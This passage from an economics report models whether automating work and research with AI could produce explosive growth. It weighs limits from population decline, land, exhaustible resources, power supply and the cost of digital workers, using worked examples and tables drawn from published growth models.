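| Constant, people do research | ×2.2 | 0.4% | Rises without limit |
| Falls 0.5% a year, people do research | ×2.0 | 0.3% | Approaches ×2.8 |
| Falls 1% a year, people do research | ×1.8 | 0.2% | Approaches ×2.2 |
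| As above, losing 0.1% of technology a year | ×1.7 | 0.1% | Peaks at ×1.75 after about 150 years, then falls |

After a century, the cases with human researchers differ much less from each other than from continued 2% growth. Most of the loss comes from the number of researchers no longer rising. Total output is more sensitive to population than income per person is. If population falls by 1% a year, output after a century is about a third below its starting level, even though income per person has risen by 84%.

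How bad the ceiling would be depends partly on values. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides discussing Jones's paper, Kortum (2022) feels wistful imagining the last million people on earth, but isn't sure he cares if they are "only 2.7 times richer than us". Jones counts the people who will never live as part of the loss, along with the income.

### When policy comes too late

Jones also asks whether a government could avoid the ceiling by encouraging people to have more children. In his model, parents divide their time between work and raising children. They don't consider that their children may have ideas that benefit everybody, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. A planner who considers these ideas may prefer a growing population. With the values Jones chooses, population falls by 0.5% a year without intervention. Under the best policy,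 population eventually grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%.

If ideas are so hard to find that additional people contribute little, even the planner lets the population shrink. Whether a growing population is possible also depends on how the planner values consumption and descendants. In one variation Jones tries, that option disappears when r is 0.375 and returns when r is 1.

The policy also has to begin in time. The longer a population shrinks, the more knowledge there is relative to the number of people, and the less one more inventor adds to progress. In Jones's example, the turning point comes when technology is growing at just under 0.1% a year. After that, the best policy still leads to a shrinking population and a ceiling on income. By his equations, an economy where technology now grows at 2% a year would reach this point in about 260 years, when its population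 would be about a quarter of its original size. People would still be physically able to have more children, but the planner would no longer think the extra ideas were worth the time.

In the example, the policy raises the share of time people spend raising children from an eighth to 46% from the start, and the birth rate almost quadruples. No child subsidy has had an effect of that size. Jones chose the model for its simplicity and does not offer it as a forecast, so the finding that a deadline exists is more informative than the date the model gives.

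Population might also recover without a policy. Groups with large families could become a larger share of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews are doing in Israel, or medicine could lower death rates so much that even small families would be enough. Jones adds that AI might produce ideas in place of the missing people.

A smaller population also has more land per person. With the exponents used here, this effect alone raises income per person by 0.14% for each 1% fall in population, so income per person would have no strict ceiling if the population shrank forever. Jones doubts that this could continue, and asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to himself would have an enormous income. He would if labour and land could always replace each other as easily as the production function assumes. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, extra land becomes almost worthless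 once there are too few people to use it, and income per person again has a ceiling.

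## Land and exhaustible resources

The elasticity of substitution (σ) also determines how much a fixed supply of land would hold back an economy in which everything else multiplies. Full automation is the extreme case. Machines do all the work, including research, so output can add to every input except land. Suppose for now that such an economy exists. With σ = 1, its production function is

Y = A K^(1−c) T^c.

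Capital now has labour's exponent as well as its own, so the exponents on the inputs that respond to output sum to 1 − c + r. Growth accelerates if r exceeds c, just as it did when population followed output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts natural resources' share of income below 5%, with no clear upward trend. That share implies a c below 0.05, which is far too small to stop the acceleration if r is 0.32.

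Land would matter little even if technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of research spending. Output would then grow steadily at that rate divided by land's share, c. If technology improves by 1.4% a year and c is 5%, output grows by 28% a year, compared with about 2.1% in an economy with a fixed number of workers and a capital share of one third. Growth would be exponential instead of superexponential, but Trammell and Korinek call this difference a technicality when land's share is this small.

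### When land becomes scarce

These results require land's share to stay at 5% however many machines are used on the same land. It does when σ = 1, because if land becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, firms use 1% less land per machine, and the ratio of their spending on the two stays the same. When σ = 0.5, they use only 0.5% less, so land's share of their spending rises.

A production function with σ = 0.5 and an initial land share of 5% is

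Y = A / (0.95/K + 0.05/T),

where K, T and A all start at 1. If the number of machines doubles, land's share rises from 5% to 9.5%. With 19 times as many machines, it is 50%. No number of machines can raise output above 20A, because the term 0.05/T never shrinks.

To see the effect on growth, suppose the economy spends fixed fractions of its output on machines and research, machines never wear out, λ = 1, and r = 0.32. Capital is then the sum of all past investment, and A^β rises in line with the sum of all past research. If A equals K^0.32 at the start, it does so throughout. The table compares this economy with one where σ = 1, with both starting at 10% growth.

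| Year | σ = 1: growth, output | σ = 0.5: growth, output | σ = 0.5: land's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, ×1 | 10%, ×1 | 5% |
| 10 | 12.7%, ×3.1 | 11.8%, ×3.0 | 11% |
| 20 | 17.4%, ×13.5 | 11.9%, ×10 | 27% |
| 30 | 27.6%, ×119 | 8.3%, ×28 | 53% |
| 40 | 67%, ×7,600 | 4.6%, ×52 | 73% |
| 60 | infinite since year 47 | 1.8%, ×93 | 90% |

With σ = 0.5, output growth peaks at 12.2% in year 16, when output is six times its initial level. By year 26 growth has fallen back to 10%, and it continues to fall. The superexponential phase ends without any change in r, σ or the amount of land. The number of machines grows fastest when land's share reaches 0.32, the value of r. Output growth peaks earlier, at a share of 0.19, because a rising land share also reduces what each further machine adds. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as technology improves, and that improvement slows as ideas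 get harder to find.

The size of the boom depends very strongly on σ. With σ = 0.5, the ratio of land's share to capital's rises in proportion to the number of machines, but with σ = 0.8 it rises only with the fourth root of that number. Growth in the σ = 0.8 case peaks at 35% a year, after output has risen about 11,000-fold. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production and research soon would still bring a substantial period of acceleration, because the resource share starts so low. This example supports their conclusion when σ is 0.8, but hardly does when σ is 0.5.

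If σ is above 1, land's share shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, and growth accelerates as if land did not exist.

### Resources that use destroys

The stock of oil only shrinks, so yearly use has to fall towards zero. In 1972 a report for the Club of Rome, *The Limits to Growth*, predicted that this would end in collapse. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz replied in 1974 with papers that Groth (2007), in *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*, treats as a single model. Its production function is the usual one with E, the amount of the resource used each year, in place of land:

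Y = A K^a L^b E^c.

Solow assumed that technology and population did not change and that machines lasted forever. He found that consumption could then stay constant forever if, and only if, a is larger than c. The reason is clearest when the economy invests exactly the income it earns from the resource, a policy later known as Hartwick's rule. Output and investment then stay constant, so capital rises by the same amount each year. To keep output constant as capital grows, E has to fall in proportion to K^(−a/c). If a is larger than c, E falls fast enough for total use over all time to be finite. If the two are equal, E falls like 1/K, and total use eventually exceeds any stock.

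Suppose output is 100, capital is 300, a is 0.3 and c is 0.05. The economy invests 5 a year and doubles its capital in 60 years. By then it needs only 1/64 as much oil a year, and a stock equal to 12 years of initial use would last forever. This suspiciously small figure follows from assuming that σ = 1, so that machines can replace oil without limit. It also requires machines that never wear out. With depreciation and no technical progress, consumption has to fall eventually.

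If σ is below 1, even everlasting machines are not enough to sustain output. With E in place of T in the formula from the land example, output per barrel can never exceed 20A. If the stock equals 50 years of initial use and technology is constant, the economy's total future output is less than 1,000 years' worth of its initial output, so output must eventually shrink. Increasing returns to scale don't change this, because output still goes to zero as the resource runs out. If σ is above 1, machines and workers can produce something without any oil, so running out of it does not end production.

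Stiglitz added technical progress. With σ = 1, technology improving at rate τ, population growing at rate n and use of the resource falling at rate u, steady growth per person is

(τ − cn − cu)/(1 − a).

An economy can make u as small as it likes by using the resource slowly enough, so output per person can grow if τ is larger than cn. If c is 0.05 and population grows by 1% a year, technology only has to improve by more than 0.05% a year. If technology improves by 1.4% a year while population stays constant and resource use falls by 2% a year, output per person grows by 1.86% a year, compared with 2% if production didn't need the resource.

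General progress of this kind isn't a safe remedy when σ is below 1. Progress in using the resource itself is then what counts. If each barrel does 3% more work every year while the number of barrels falls by 2%, the effective supply rises. In an example Groth takes from Dasgupta, power stations burned nearly seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity around 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s, an improvement of about 3% a year. Dasgupta and Heal also considered a single breakthrough at an unknown date, such as a lasting source of energy, that would make the old resource unnecessary.

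### When growth has to produce its own technology

In Stiglitz's model, technology improves without anyone working on it. Groth and Schou (2002) drop this assumption in *Can non-renewable resources alleviate the knife-edge character of endogenous growth?* They hoped that a dwindling resource might remove the knife-edge condition from models in which growth sustains itself. The resource might hold growth back enough that an exponent of capital somewhat above 1 would produce steady rather than explosive growth.

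With a as the exponent of capital, broadly defined to include knowledge and skills, they find that steady growth per person is technically possible in two cases. Either a is above 1, or a + b is above 1 and the population is growing. The growth rate g has to satisfy

(1 − a)g + cu = (a + b − 1)n.

In the first case, with a constant population, this gives g = cu/(a − 1). If a is 1.05, c is 0.05 and use falls by 2% a year, growth is 2%. But if a is 1.01, the same formula gives 10%. The path is also unstable, since an economy pushed off it does not tend to return. Steady growth therefore requires an exact starting point instead of an exact value of the exponent.

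The second case can be stable. In Groth and Schou's example, a is 0.9, b is 0.25, c is 0.02 and population grows by 1% a year. Consumption per person then grows by 1.3% a year. This is semi-endogenous growth again, except that the resource slows it. If a is below 1, only slower depletion can raise the long-run growth rate, so a tax on extraction affects that rate but an investment subsidy does not.

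Many other models give more optimistic results because their research sector uses only people and ideas. Groth objects that laboratories need heating, computers and equipment, and producing these uses up resources. Once research depends on the resource, even indirectly, growth again needs either a rising population or implausibly strong returns. The objection is stronger if machines do the research, because every calculation uses electricity.

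A fully automated economy would be in the unstable case, because the exponents of its accumulable inputs sum to more than 1 whenever r exceeds c. With σ = 1 and the resource in place of land, growth is constant only at

g = cu/(r − c).

With c at 0.05, r at 0.32 and resource use falling by 2% a year, the threshold growth rate is 0.37% a year. If the economy grows faster than this, its machines and research more than offset depletion, and growth accelerates. If it grows more slowly, they don't offset depletion, and output eventually falls. An economy that had just automated all its work would probably be growing much faster than 0.37% a year, so an exhaustible resource would stop its growth only if σ were low.

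### How replaceable are energy and land?

Prices so far show little sign of depletion. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, production declines and prices rise at the rate of interest. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, collected data on 65 non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018 and found that real prices fluctuated strongly around flat or falling trends. They attribute this to investment in extraction technology, which turns unusable deposits into usable reserves, so for three centuries these reserves have behaved more like an input that can be accumulated.

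Estimates of σ for energy range from far below 1 to above 1. Trammell and Korinek report that studies often find values much lower than 1 over short periods and considerably higher values over long periods. A factory can't run its existing machines on much less electricity this year, but it can buy more efficient ones when they wear out. Groth cites a 2000 review by Eric Neumayer that found the evidence on capital and energy inconclusive. Groth and Schou note that a 1992 study by William Nordhaus may point to a value above 1 for the United States. For capital and labour, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, which includes both values used in the land example. If σ for land were equally uncertain, the peak growth rate could be 12% or 35%.

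The low and stable income share of natural resources is consistent with σ equal to 1. It is also consistent with σ well below 1 if people kept finding ways to get more out of each acre and barrel, which Trammell and Korinek think is the more likely explanation. The difference becomes important when growth speeds up. With σ below 1, the share stays constant only if resource-saving technology improves as fast as output per unit of the resource. If the resource is fixed and the economy grows at 30% a year, that technology must also improve by 30% a year. A sevenfold improvement, which took power stations about 60 years, would have to happen every seven and a half years.

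The long-run estimates may also be the wrong ones to use. At 30% growth, output doubles every 2.6 years, long before most buildings and machines are due for replacement. Firms would have less time to adapt to each doubling, so the low short-run values of σ are probably more appropriate.

### How much room is left

The land example assumes that every machine adds to the pressure on a fixed input, which is too pessimistic for now. Most of the earth's habitable land has no buildings on it, and most sunlight falls where there are no solar panels. Until an economy has used up this land and sunlight, it can invest output to get more built-up land and more energy, so both can still be accumulated.

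Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the room for expansion by comparing present use with the physical maximum. By their figures, the earth receives 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight and people use energy at 4 × 10^13 watts, so energy use could grow about 1,100-fold. Built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow 67-fold. If output needs energy and land in fixed proportion, growth of 30% a year would use up the sunlight in 27 years and the land in 16.

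The energy figures understate the room for expansion. Satellites measure about 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre above the atmosphere. Over the area of the earth's disc, this is 1.7 × 10^17 watts, of which about half reaches the ground. World energy use is about 600 exajoules a year, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts. Each correction is by a factor of about two and raises the estimate, so energy use could expand about 4,600-fold. This is close to the estimate of Trammell and Korinek, who put energy use at less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight at the surface. But nobody can use all of this sunlight. Solar panels covering all dry land and converting 20% of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 260 times present energy use.

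| Limit | Possible increase | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All habitable land built up | 67-fold | 16 |
| Solar panels on all land, 20% efficient | 260-fold | 21 |
| All sunlight, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | 1,100-fold | 27 |
| All sunlight at the surface, corrected | 4,600-fold | 32 |

A fourfold error in the amount of usable energy changes the 27-year estimate by only about five years, because output growing at 30% a year quadruples in that time. For the same reason, efficiency gains at historical rates would add little: if each unit of output needed 2% less energy every year, the estimate would rise to 29 years. At 3% growth, by contrast, the land alone would last 142 years.

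Land is the tighter limit. The 67-fold figure assumes that people build on every farm and forest. If they built on only a third of habitable land, there would be room for a 22-fold increase, or 12 years of 30% growth. Taller buildings would help by partly replacing land with capital.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits would still allow explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. This is slightly generous, because a hundredfold increase spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, and a 67-fold increase is 23%. Growth would exceed 30% only if it were uneven. Their main point still holds, because an economy could grow faster than 30% a year for a decade or more before it ran out of land. Metals are unlikely to run out sooner. Rare earths, for example, occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, and an economy with enough energy could extract them.

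Leaving the earth would raise the limits but not remove them. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that access to empty space can't expand faster than light. The volume within reach would then grow with the cube of time. Its growth rate would be 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years, so growth would be subexponential however much output people invested in expansion.

The same review also estimates the risk of a new bottleneck from history alone. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the beginning of farming, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another before growth rates rise another tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu give a substantially lower figure, partly because of the room for expansion. Neither number warrants much confidence, because the historical rate is based on a single event.

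### Power supply

A more immediate objection is that an economy can't use sunlight until it has built panels, power lines and transformers in the right places. Trammell and Korinek cite figures indicating that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 can perform about 10^22 calculations a second, a capacity that has doubled about every ten months for six years. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 a second and draws 700 watts. At that efficiency, the whole stock needs about 7 gigawatts, or perhaps 10 with servers and cooling, compared with the average of about 3,500 gigawatts that the world's power stations produce.

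Chips use about 0.3% of the world's electricity on this estimate, but at the present rate of doubling they would need all of it in seven years. Even if the power needed per calculation fell by 30% every year, they would need all of it in 12 years, before any of the physical limits in the table would be reached. Data centres would run short much earlier where demand is concentrated, since a surplus on one grid is of little use on another.

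Power supply can still be accumulated, however, because an economy with more output can build more of it. The difficulty is that building takes time, say five years. In an economy growing at 3% a year, the power stations that open today were budgeted when output was 14% lower, which hardly matters. At 30% growth, they were budgeted when output was little more than a quarter of today's level. To keep power in line with output, investors would have to spend almost four times as large a share of output on it, years before the demand existed.

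Erdil and Besiroglu model delays of this kind for capital in general and find that they lower growth only a little unless investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows. They point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so explosive growth needs only twice that peak, with AI helping to build. But China was installing equipment that other countries had already developed, and its best year is weak evidence of what a whole economy can sustain. Automation can speed up making transformers more easily than getting approval for power lines across private land. If power grew at only 10% a year and its short-run σ were close to zero, output could grow only a little faster than 10%, however many machines were waiting for power.

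## Machines that replace labour and can be built from output

Limits on land and power matter only if an economy grows fast enough to reach them. If robots and AI systems can do everything people do at work, and firms can build them from output like any other machine, then labour can be accumulated again, as it could when more food meant more people. Whether growth accelerates depends on how technology improves, and its speed depends largely on what the machines cost.

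### Constant, improving and self-financed technology

If we ignore land for now and K includes robots and AI systems as well as ordinary equipment, doubling K doubles output, so Y = AK. With constant technology, output grows exponentially at rate sA − δ, as in the earlier versions of the AK model. Those versions relied on a coincidence, because firms' learning had to raise capital's exponent from 0.3 to exactly 1. Here the exponent is 1 because machines replace labour, so labour's exponent is added to capital's. Including land would lower the exponent slightly. With a land share of 5% and no depreciation, growth that began at 30% a year would still be 21% after output had risen a thousandfold.

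If technology, A, improves at a rate g_A set outside the model, output grows at g_A + sA − δ, which rises as A rises. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, so robots that can double their numbers this year can more than double them in a later year. Growth is superexponential, but output remains finite at every date.

If machines also do the research and output pays for it, technology responds to output as well. The earlier threshold then applies, so with r = 0.32, growth accelerates if d, the returns to the physical inputs, exceeds 0.68. Without land, d is 1, so growth accelerates. Davidson describes the result as the old loop between ideas, output and people, with AI systems in place of the people.

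The table compares three economies that all start at 10% growth, with d = 1 and no depreciation.

| Year | Constant technology: growth, output | Technology improves 1.4% a year: growth, output | Output pays for automated research: growth, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, ×1 | 10%, ×1 | 10%, ×1 |
| 10 | 10%, ×2.7 | 11.3%, ×2.9 | 13.2%, ×3.1 |
| 20 | 10%, ×7.4 | 12.8%, ×9.6 | 19.4%, ×15 |
| 30 | 10%, ×20 | 14.5%, ×38 | 36.7%, ×210 |
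| 40 | 10%, ×55 | 16.5%, ×180 | 330%, ×1.8 million |

With automated research, growth that starts at 10% passes 30% after 28 years, and output becomes infinite after 41. If growth started at 3% instead, it would take 124 years to reach 30%. Passing the threshold is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades unless machines multiply quickly from the start.

People might also save less as they became richer. Trammell and Korinek show that, in standard models of saving, this could not stop the acceleration, because a higher A also raises the return on investment. Saving would fall fast enough to stop it only if people became ever less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer.

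### Automating research but not production

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is the more reliable way to raise growth. Whatever happens in research, it removes the diminishing returns to capital that arise when the number of workers is fixed.

Automating only research has a weaker effect on growth, because output still needs workers. Suppose that machines do all the research, but output is proportional to technology times labour (AL). A 1% improvement in technology then raises output, and with it the research budget, by 1%. The larger budget improves technology by only 0.32%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Growth would accelerate only if r were above 1. If extra capital can partly make up for the fixed number of workers, with an exponent of 0.3, r only has to exceed 0.7.

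For the economy as a whole, even the higher estimates of r fall short of this. Trammell and Korinek report a value of about 0.6 from Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for the declining average ability of researchers. The correction is appropriate for AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system, so average ability need not fall as it adds researchers. If capital's exponent is 0.3, adding it to r gives 0.9. Returns are much higher in the fields that supply automated research, at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for AI software. If progress in these fields were enough to speed up research in general, growth could accelerate even though production still needed workers.

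Even if automated research were not enough to keep growth accelerating, it would raise growth for a while. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. In the long run, though, technology would grow at r/(1 − r) times the workforce's growth rate, n. That is 0.47n, compared with 0.32n when people do the research. The lasting benefit might come from inventing the machines that automate production.

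There may also be a limit to how fast research can advance, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and investors may stop funding inventions if rivals make each one obsolete too quickly. If these limits held technology to a constant growth rate, the growth rate of a fully automated economy would still rise, as in the middle column of the table.

### Close substitutes that are not perfect

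Machines may replace workers easily without being perfect substitutes for them. In terms of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, this means a value above 1 but below infinity. The production function is

Y = A [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As capital accumulates, the ratio of capital income to labour income rises in proportion to (K/L)^ρ. Suppose capital's share starts at one third. For it to reach 80%, capital per worker has to rise 13-fold if σ is 5, 64-fold if σ is 2, and 33,000-fold if σ is 1.25. In each case output eventually becomes proportional to capital, but this takes a very long time if σ is barely above 1.

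Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulates such an economy with σ at 1.25, a constant workforce, and technology that makes capital 10% more effective every year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because each worker has so much capital to work with. If machines and workers were perfect substitutes, extra machines would not raise wages.

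Imperfect substitution also makes it harder to sustain growth without technical progress. By the time capital dominates production, output per unit of capital has fallen to a ninth of its original level if σ is 2, and to 1/243 if σ is 1.25. Even perfect substitution isn't enough if machines cost too much relative to what they produce. In the United States, there are about 29 cents of yearly output for each dollar of capital, and the owners of capital receive roughly a third of that. If machines replaced workers but still added only 10 cents a year per dollar, investing 20% of output would give growth of 2% a year before depreciation, and most machines wear out faster than 2% a year. The fast growth in these models therefore requires machines that produce much more per dollar than today's capital does.

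### Hanson's early estimate

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumed that computers would become cheap enough for this. The exponents in that model are 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. They sum to 0.77, so the model has decreasing returns, which keep growth from accelerating. Before computers can replace people, growth is

g = (g_A + 0.25n + 0.02p)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.02),

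where p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets g_A at 1%, n at 1.5% and p at 35%, which means that prices halve every two years. The result is 4.3%. When computers take over all the work, they also take over labour's exponent:

g = (g_A + 0.27p)/(1 − 0.5 − 0.27).

Growth is now 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. Nearly all of the increase comes from falling computer prices. If these prices stopped falling as soon as automation was complete, growth would be 4.3% again under the second formula. If they halved every ten years instead of every two, it would be about 12%.

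In a variation, technology improves with experience instead of at a rate set outside the model. Moving less than 4% of labour's exponent to computers then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more makes growth accelerate without limit. The model is this sensitive because it starts close to the threshold. In this report's terms, its accumulable inputs have a sum of 0.91 before any automation. Hanson prefers the version where the rate of progress is set outside the model because it is more conservative. To support such high growth, he cites his own projection from historical trends that the economy would switch to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

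### What a digital worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether digital workers would be cheap enough for explosive growth even if neither technology nor hardware prices improved. A digital worker here is enough computing hardware to do an average American worker's job, and it costs q dollars. Output is Y = A M^0.7 K^0.3, where M is the number of digital workers and K is all other capital. They choose A to match the US economy of 2019, which had 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into digital workers. Without depreciation, it is then about

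g = 1,260 s/q^0.7.

If the economy invests 20% of its output, growth reaches 30% a year when a digital worker costs $15,000.

By their estimate, a digital worker cost exactly that much, $15,000, in 2023. An Nvidia H100 chip sold for about $30,000 and could perform 4 × 10^15 operations a second. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second and AI software is equally efficient, a chip at 40% utilisation could run 1.6 digital workers. Each would cost $18,750, or $15,000 after their rounding. They also mention a $30,000 energy bill over three years, which would double the cost, but a 700-watt chip uses only about $2,000 of electricity in that time.

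A rough update to 2026 can use Nvidia's B200, which performs 9 × 10^15 operations a second by the same measure. Nvidia's chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, and buyers may now pay more or less. If the chip costs $35,000, a digital worker costs about $9,700. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on the details. The last column assumes that chips lose 30% of their value a year and other capital loses 5%.

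| Assumptions | Cost per digital worker | Growth without depreciation | Growth with depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | 10% |
| B200, same method | $9,700 | 41% | 20% |
| B200, ordinary calculations | $19,400 | 25% | 6% |
| As above, with data centre doubling the cost | $39,000 | 16% | Below zero |
| B200, same method, brain ten times as fast | $97,000 | 8% | Below zero |

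The third row is needed because both estimates use Nvidia's headline speeds, which count calculations the chip can skip when many of the numbers are zero. The speed for ordinary calculations is half as high. "Below zero" means digital workers would wear out faster than their output could replace them, so the economy would still rely on people.

Depreciation matters more than Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their main calculation, which treats it as negligible. They note that a rate of 30% for all capital would require the economy to invest 40% of its output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have invested that much. The speed of the brain is even less certain. Nordhaus uses 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times the figure behind the first four rows. Hardware prices have been halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate it would take 25 years to make up the difference. But AI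 software could turn out to be more efficient than the brain, which would lower the cost.

A less obvious problem is that these digital workers have very little equipment. If each costs $15,000, the best mix gives every digital worker about $6,400 of other capital, compared with $390,000 for an American worker in 2019. The production function implies that a worker with a sixtieth of the usual buildings and machines still produces 29% as much, because it sets σ between workers and equipment at 1. If σ is 0.6, which is within the range the same review cites for capital and labour, the best achievable growth falls from 30% to 14%, even without depreciation.

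Physical work also requires robots. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. If every digital worker needed one, growth without depreciation would be 7%. If each robot cost $10,000, it would be 21%.

Replacing people would be profitable at far higher machine prices than these. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start building robots when a dollar spent on robots adds as much to output as a dollar spent on equipment. With the American figures, this happens when a machine that does a whole job costs less than about $900,000, or about $230,000 if it loses 30% of its value a year. As wages rise, even expensive machines eventually become worth building. An economy could therefore automate nearly all its work while machines were still much too expensive to allow 30% growth.

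### How quickly machines can multiply

American capital in 2019 was worth 3.5 years of output. At an investment rate of 20%, building the same amount again would take more than 17 years, even if nothing wore out. Factories that ran day and night without staff could shorten that time, but output per dollar of capital would have to rise about fivefold for growth to reach 30% a year before depreciation.

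Recent doubling times for machines vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, their number doubles in eight years. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, according to a 2025 estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite.

Neither figure measures how fast machines can reproduce. People still build both kinds, and demand has limited the growth of robots more than any technical maximum has. Chips have multiplied so fast partly because they started from a small share of spending. If the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years, spending on chips must have grown by about 74% a year to produce their doubling time. Information-processing equipment was still less than 2% of US output in 2024, while Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation puts 14%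 of output into digital workers. At the recent pace, spending could grow from 2% to 14% of output in about four years. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, and computing capacity could grow faster only if chip designers made each dollar buy more of it.

Construction delays slow growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu model them by letting actual investment adjust gradually to the amount people want to invest. If growth would be 30% without delays, an average delay of one year lowers it to 24%, two years to 21% and five years to 16%. These reductions are modest compared with the effect of machine costs, but even a one-year delay would keep this economy below the threshold for explosive growth.

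### Is the result a knife-edge?

Samuel Hammond's essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) calls the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu a "trivial consequence" of the AK model's knife-edge.

When technology is constant, the boundary between fading and accelerating growth is an exponent of exactly 1. When output also pays for research, the boundary falls to 0.68, so the exponent could drop from 1 by almost a third before growth stopped accelerating. A forecast of steady exponential growth therefore requires an exponent of exactly 0.68, as Erdil and Besiroglu show, while growth accelerates over a wide range of values.

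An exponent just above 0.68 isn't enough for explosive growth, however. An economy that starts at 10% growth reaches 30% after 31 years if the exponent is 0.95, after 62 years if it is 0.8, and after 340 years if it is 0.7.

Hammond knows about the lower threshold but expects research returns to fall towards zero. The estimate of 0.32 already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. It implies that each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes almost nine times as much research. With land's share at 5%, r would have to fall below 0.05 to end the acceleration. That could happen, since nobody has measured r in an economy like this one. But even with r at zero and technology constant, automation could permanently raise the growth rate if land did not matter.

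Elsewhere in the essay, Hammond questions whether technology speeds up at all. Hammond thinks new products absorb the effects of additional research, as in Peretto's model, and that productivity grows by addition, as Philippon found. Neither would keep growth steady in a fully automated economy without land. If A rises by the same amount every year, so does sA, and the growth rate keeps rising. If production also required land, the growth rate would eventually fall.

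The essay also cites Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of an extra worker very low. This is the expected result of diminishing returns when only the number of workers grows. Trammell and Korinek also compare humanoid robots to immigrants, but add that with constant returns, wages recover once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. The Qatar comparison is therefore a good argument against counting digital workers without their equipment, but a weaker one against full automation.

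### More workers or richer consumers

When population followed output, a larger economy mostly meant more people living as their parents had. If machines do the work but only people consume, a hundredfold increase in output has to make each person about a hundred times richer. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that this could be harder than supporting a hundred times as many people, especially if AI does not speed up research, because people would need better goods as well as more of them.

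They answer that rich people's spending already shows what others could buy. Raising everyone to the living standards of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. This answer works better for the first decade of 30% growth than for the second. World output per person is about $14,000 a year. With a constant population, it would be about $190,000 after ten years, which many households already earn, and $2.7 million after twenty, which few people have any experience of spending every year.

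Hammond makes the related objection that profits would collapse if machine owners spent all their income on building more machines. Investment counts as output, so a boom in machine-building could raise measured growth for years. But investors build machines because they expect someone will eventually want what the machines make.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still require people. If σ is 1 in the consumer sector and capital's exponent there is 0.3, then capital that grows at 20% a year raises consumption by only 6% a year. Labour keeps a constant share of consumer spending. Consumers would experience this rapid physical transformation as an unusually good boom.

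### Nordhaus's tests

If machines were gradually becoming better substitutes for people, economic statistics should show it before growth took off. Nordhaus devised six tests for this and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Indicator | Sign of approaching acceleration | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, with data too weak to say which side |
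| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, although the share of computers had recently fallen |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss gains within it | No broad rise |

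Only capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital pointed towards acceleration, and both were moving slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If the recent trend continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. Part of its rise may come from housing or measurement problems, which would make the date even later. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near".

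In their September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek report from work in progress that extending the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusions. They also looked for self-reproducing machines in the supply chains for robots and computers, where such machines might appear first, and found little sign of them.

These results are good evidence that a gradual takeover by capital was not far advanced, but they are much weaker evidence about a sudden one. The tests extrapolate from existing machines, and a system that could do most jobs would change σ itself. If AI first automated research inside a few companies, national statistics might show almost nothing until the resulting machines were on sale. Spending would probably rise before productivity did, because an economy has to build digital workers before they can produce. A rise in spending on information-processing equipment from under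 2% of output towards 14% would therefore be an earlier warning than a change in capital's share of income, although a speculative boom would look the same at first.

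## Tasks that only people can do

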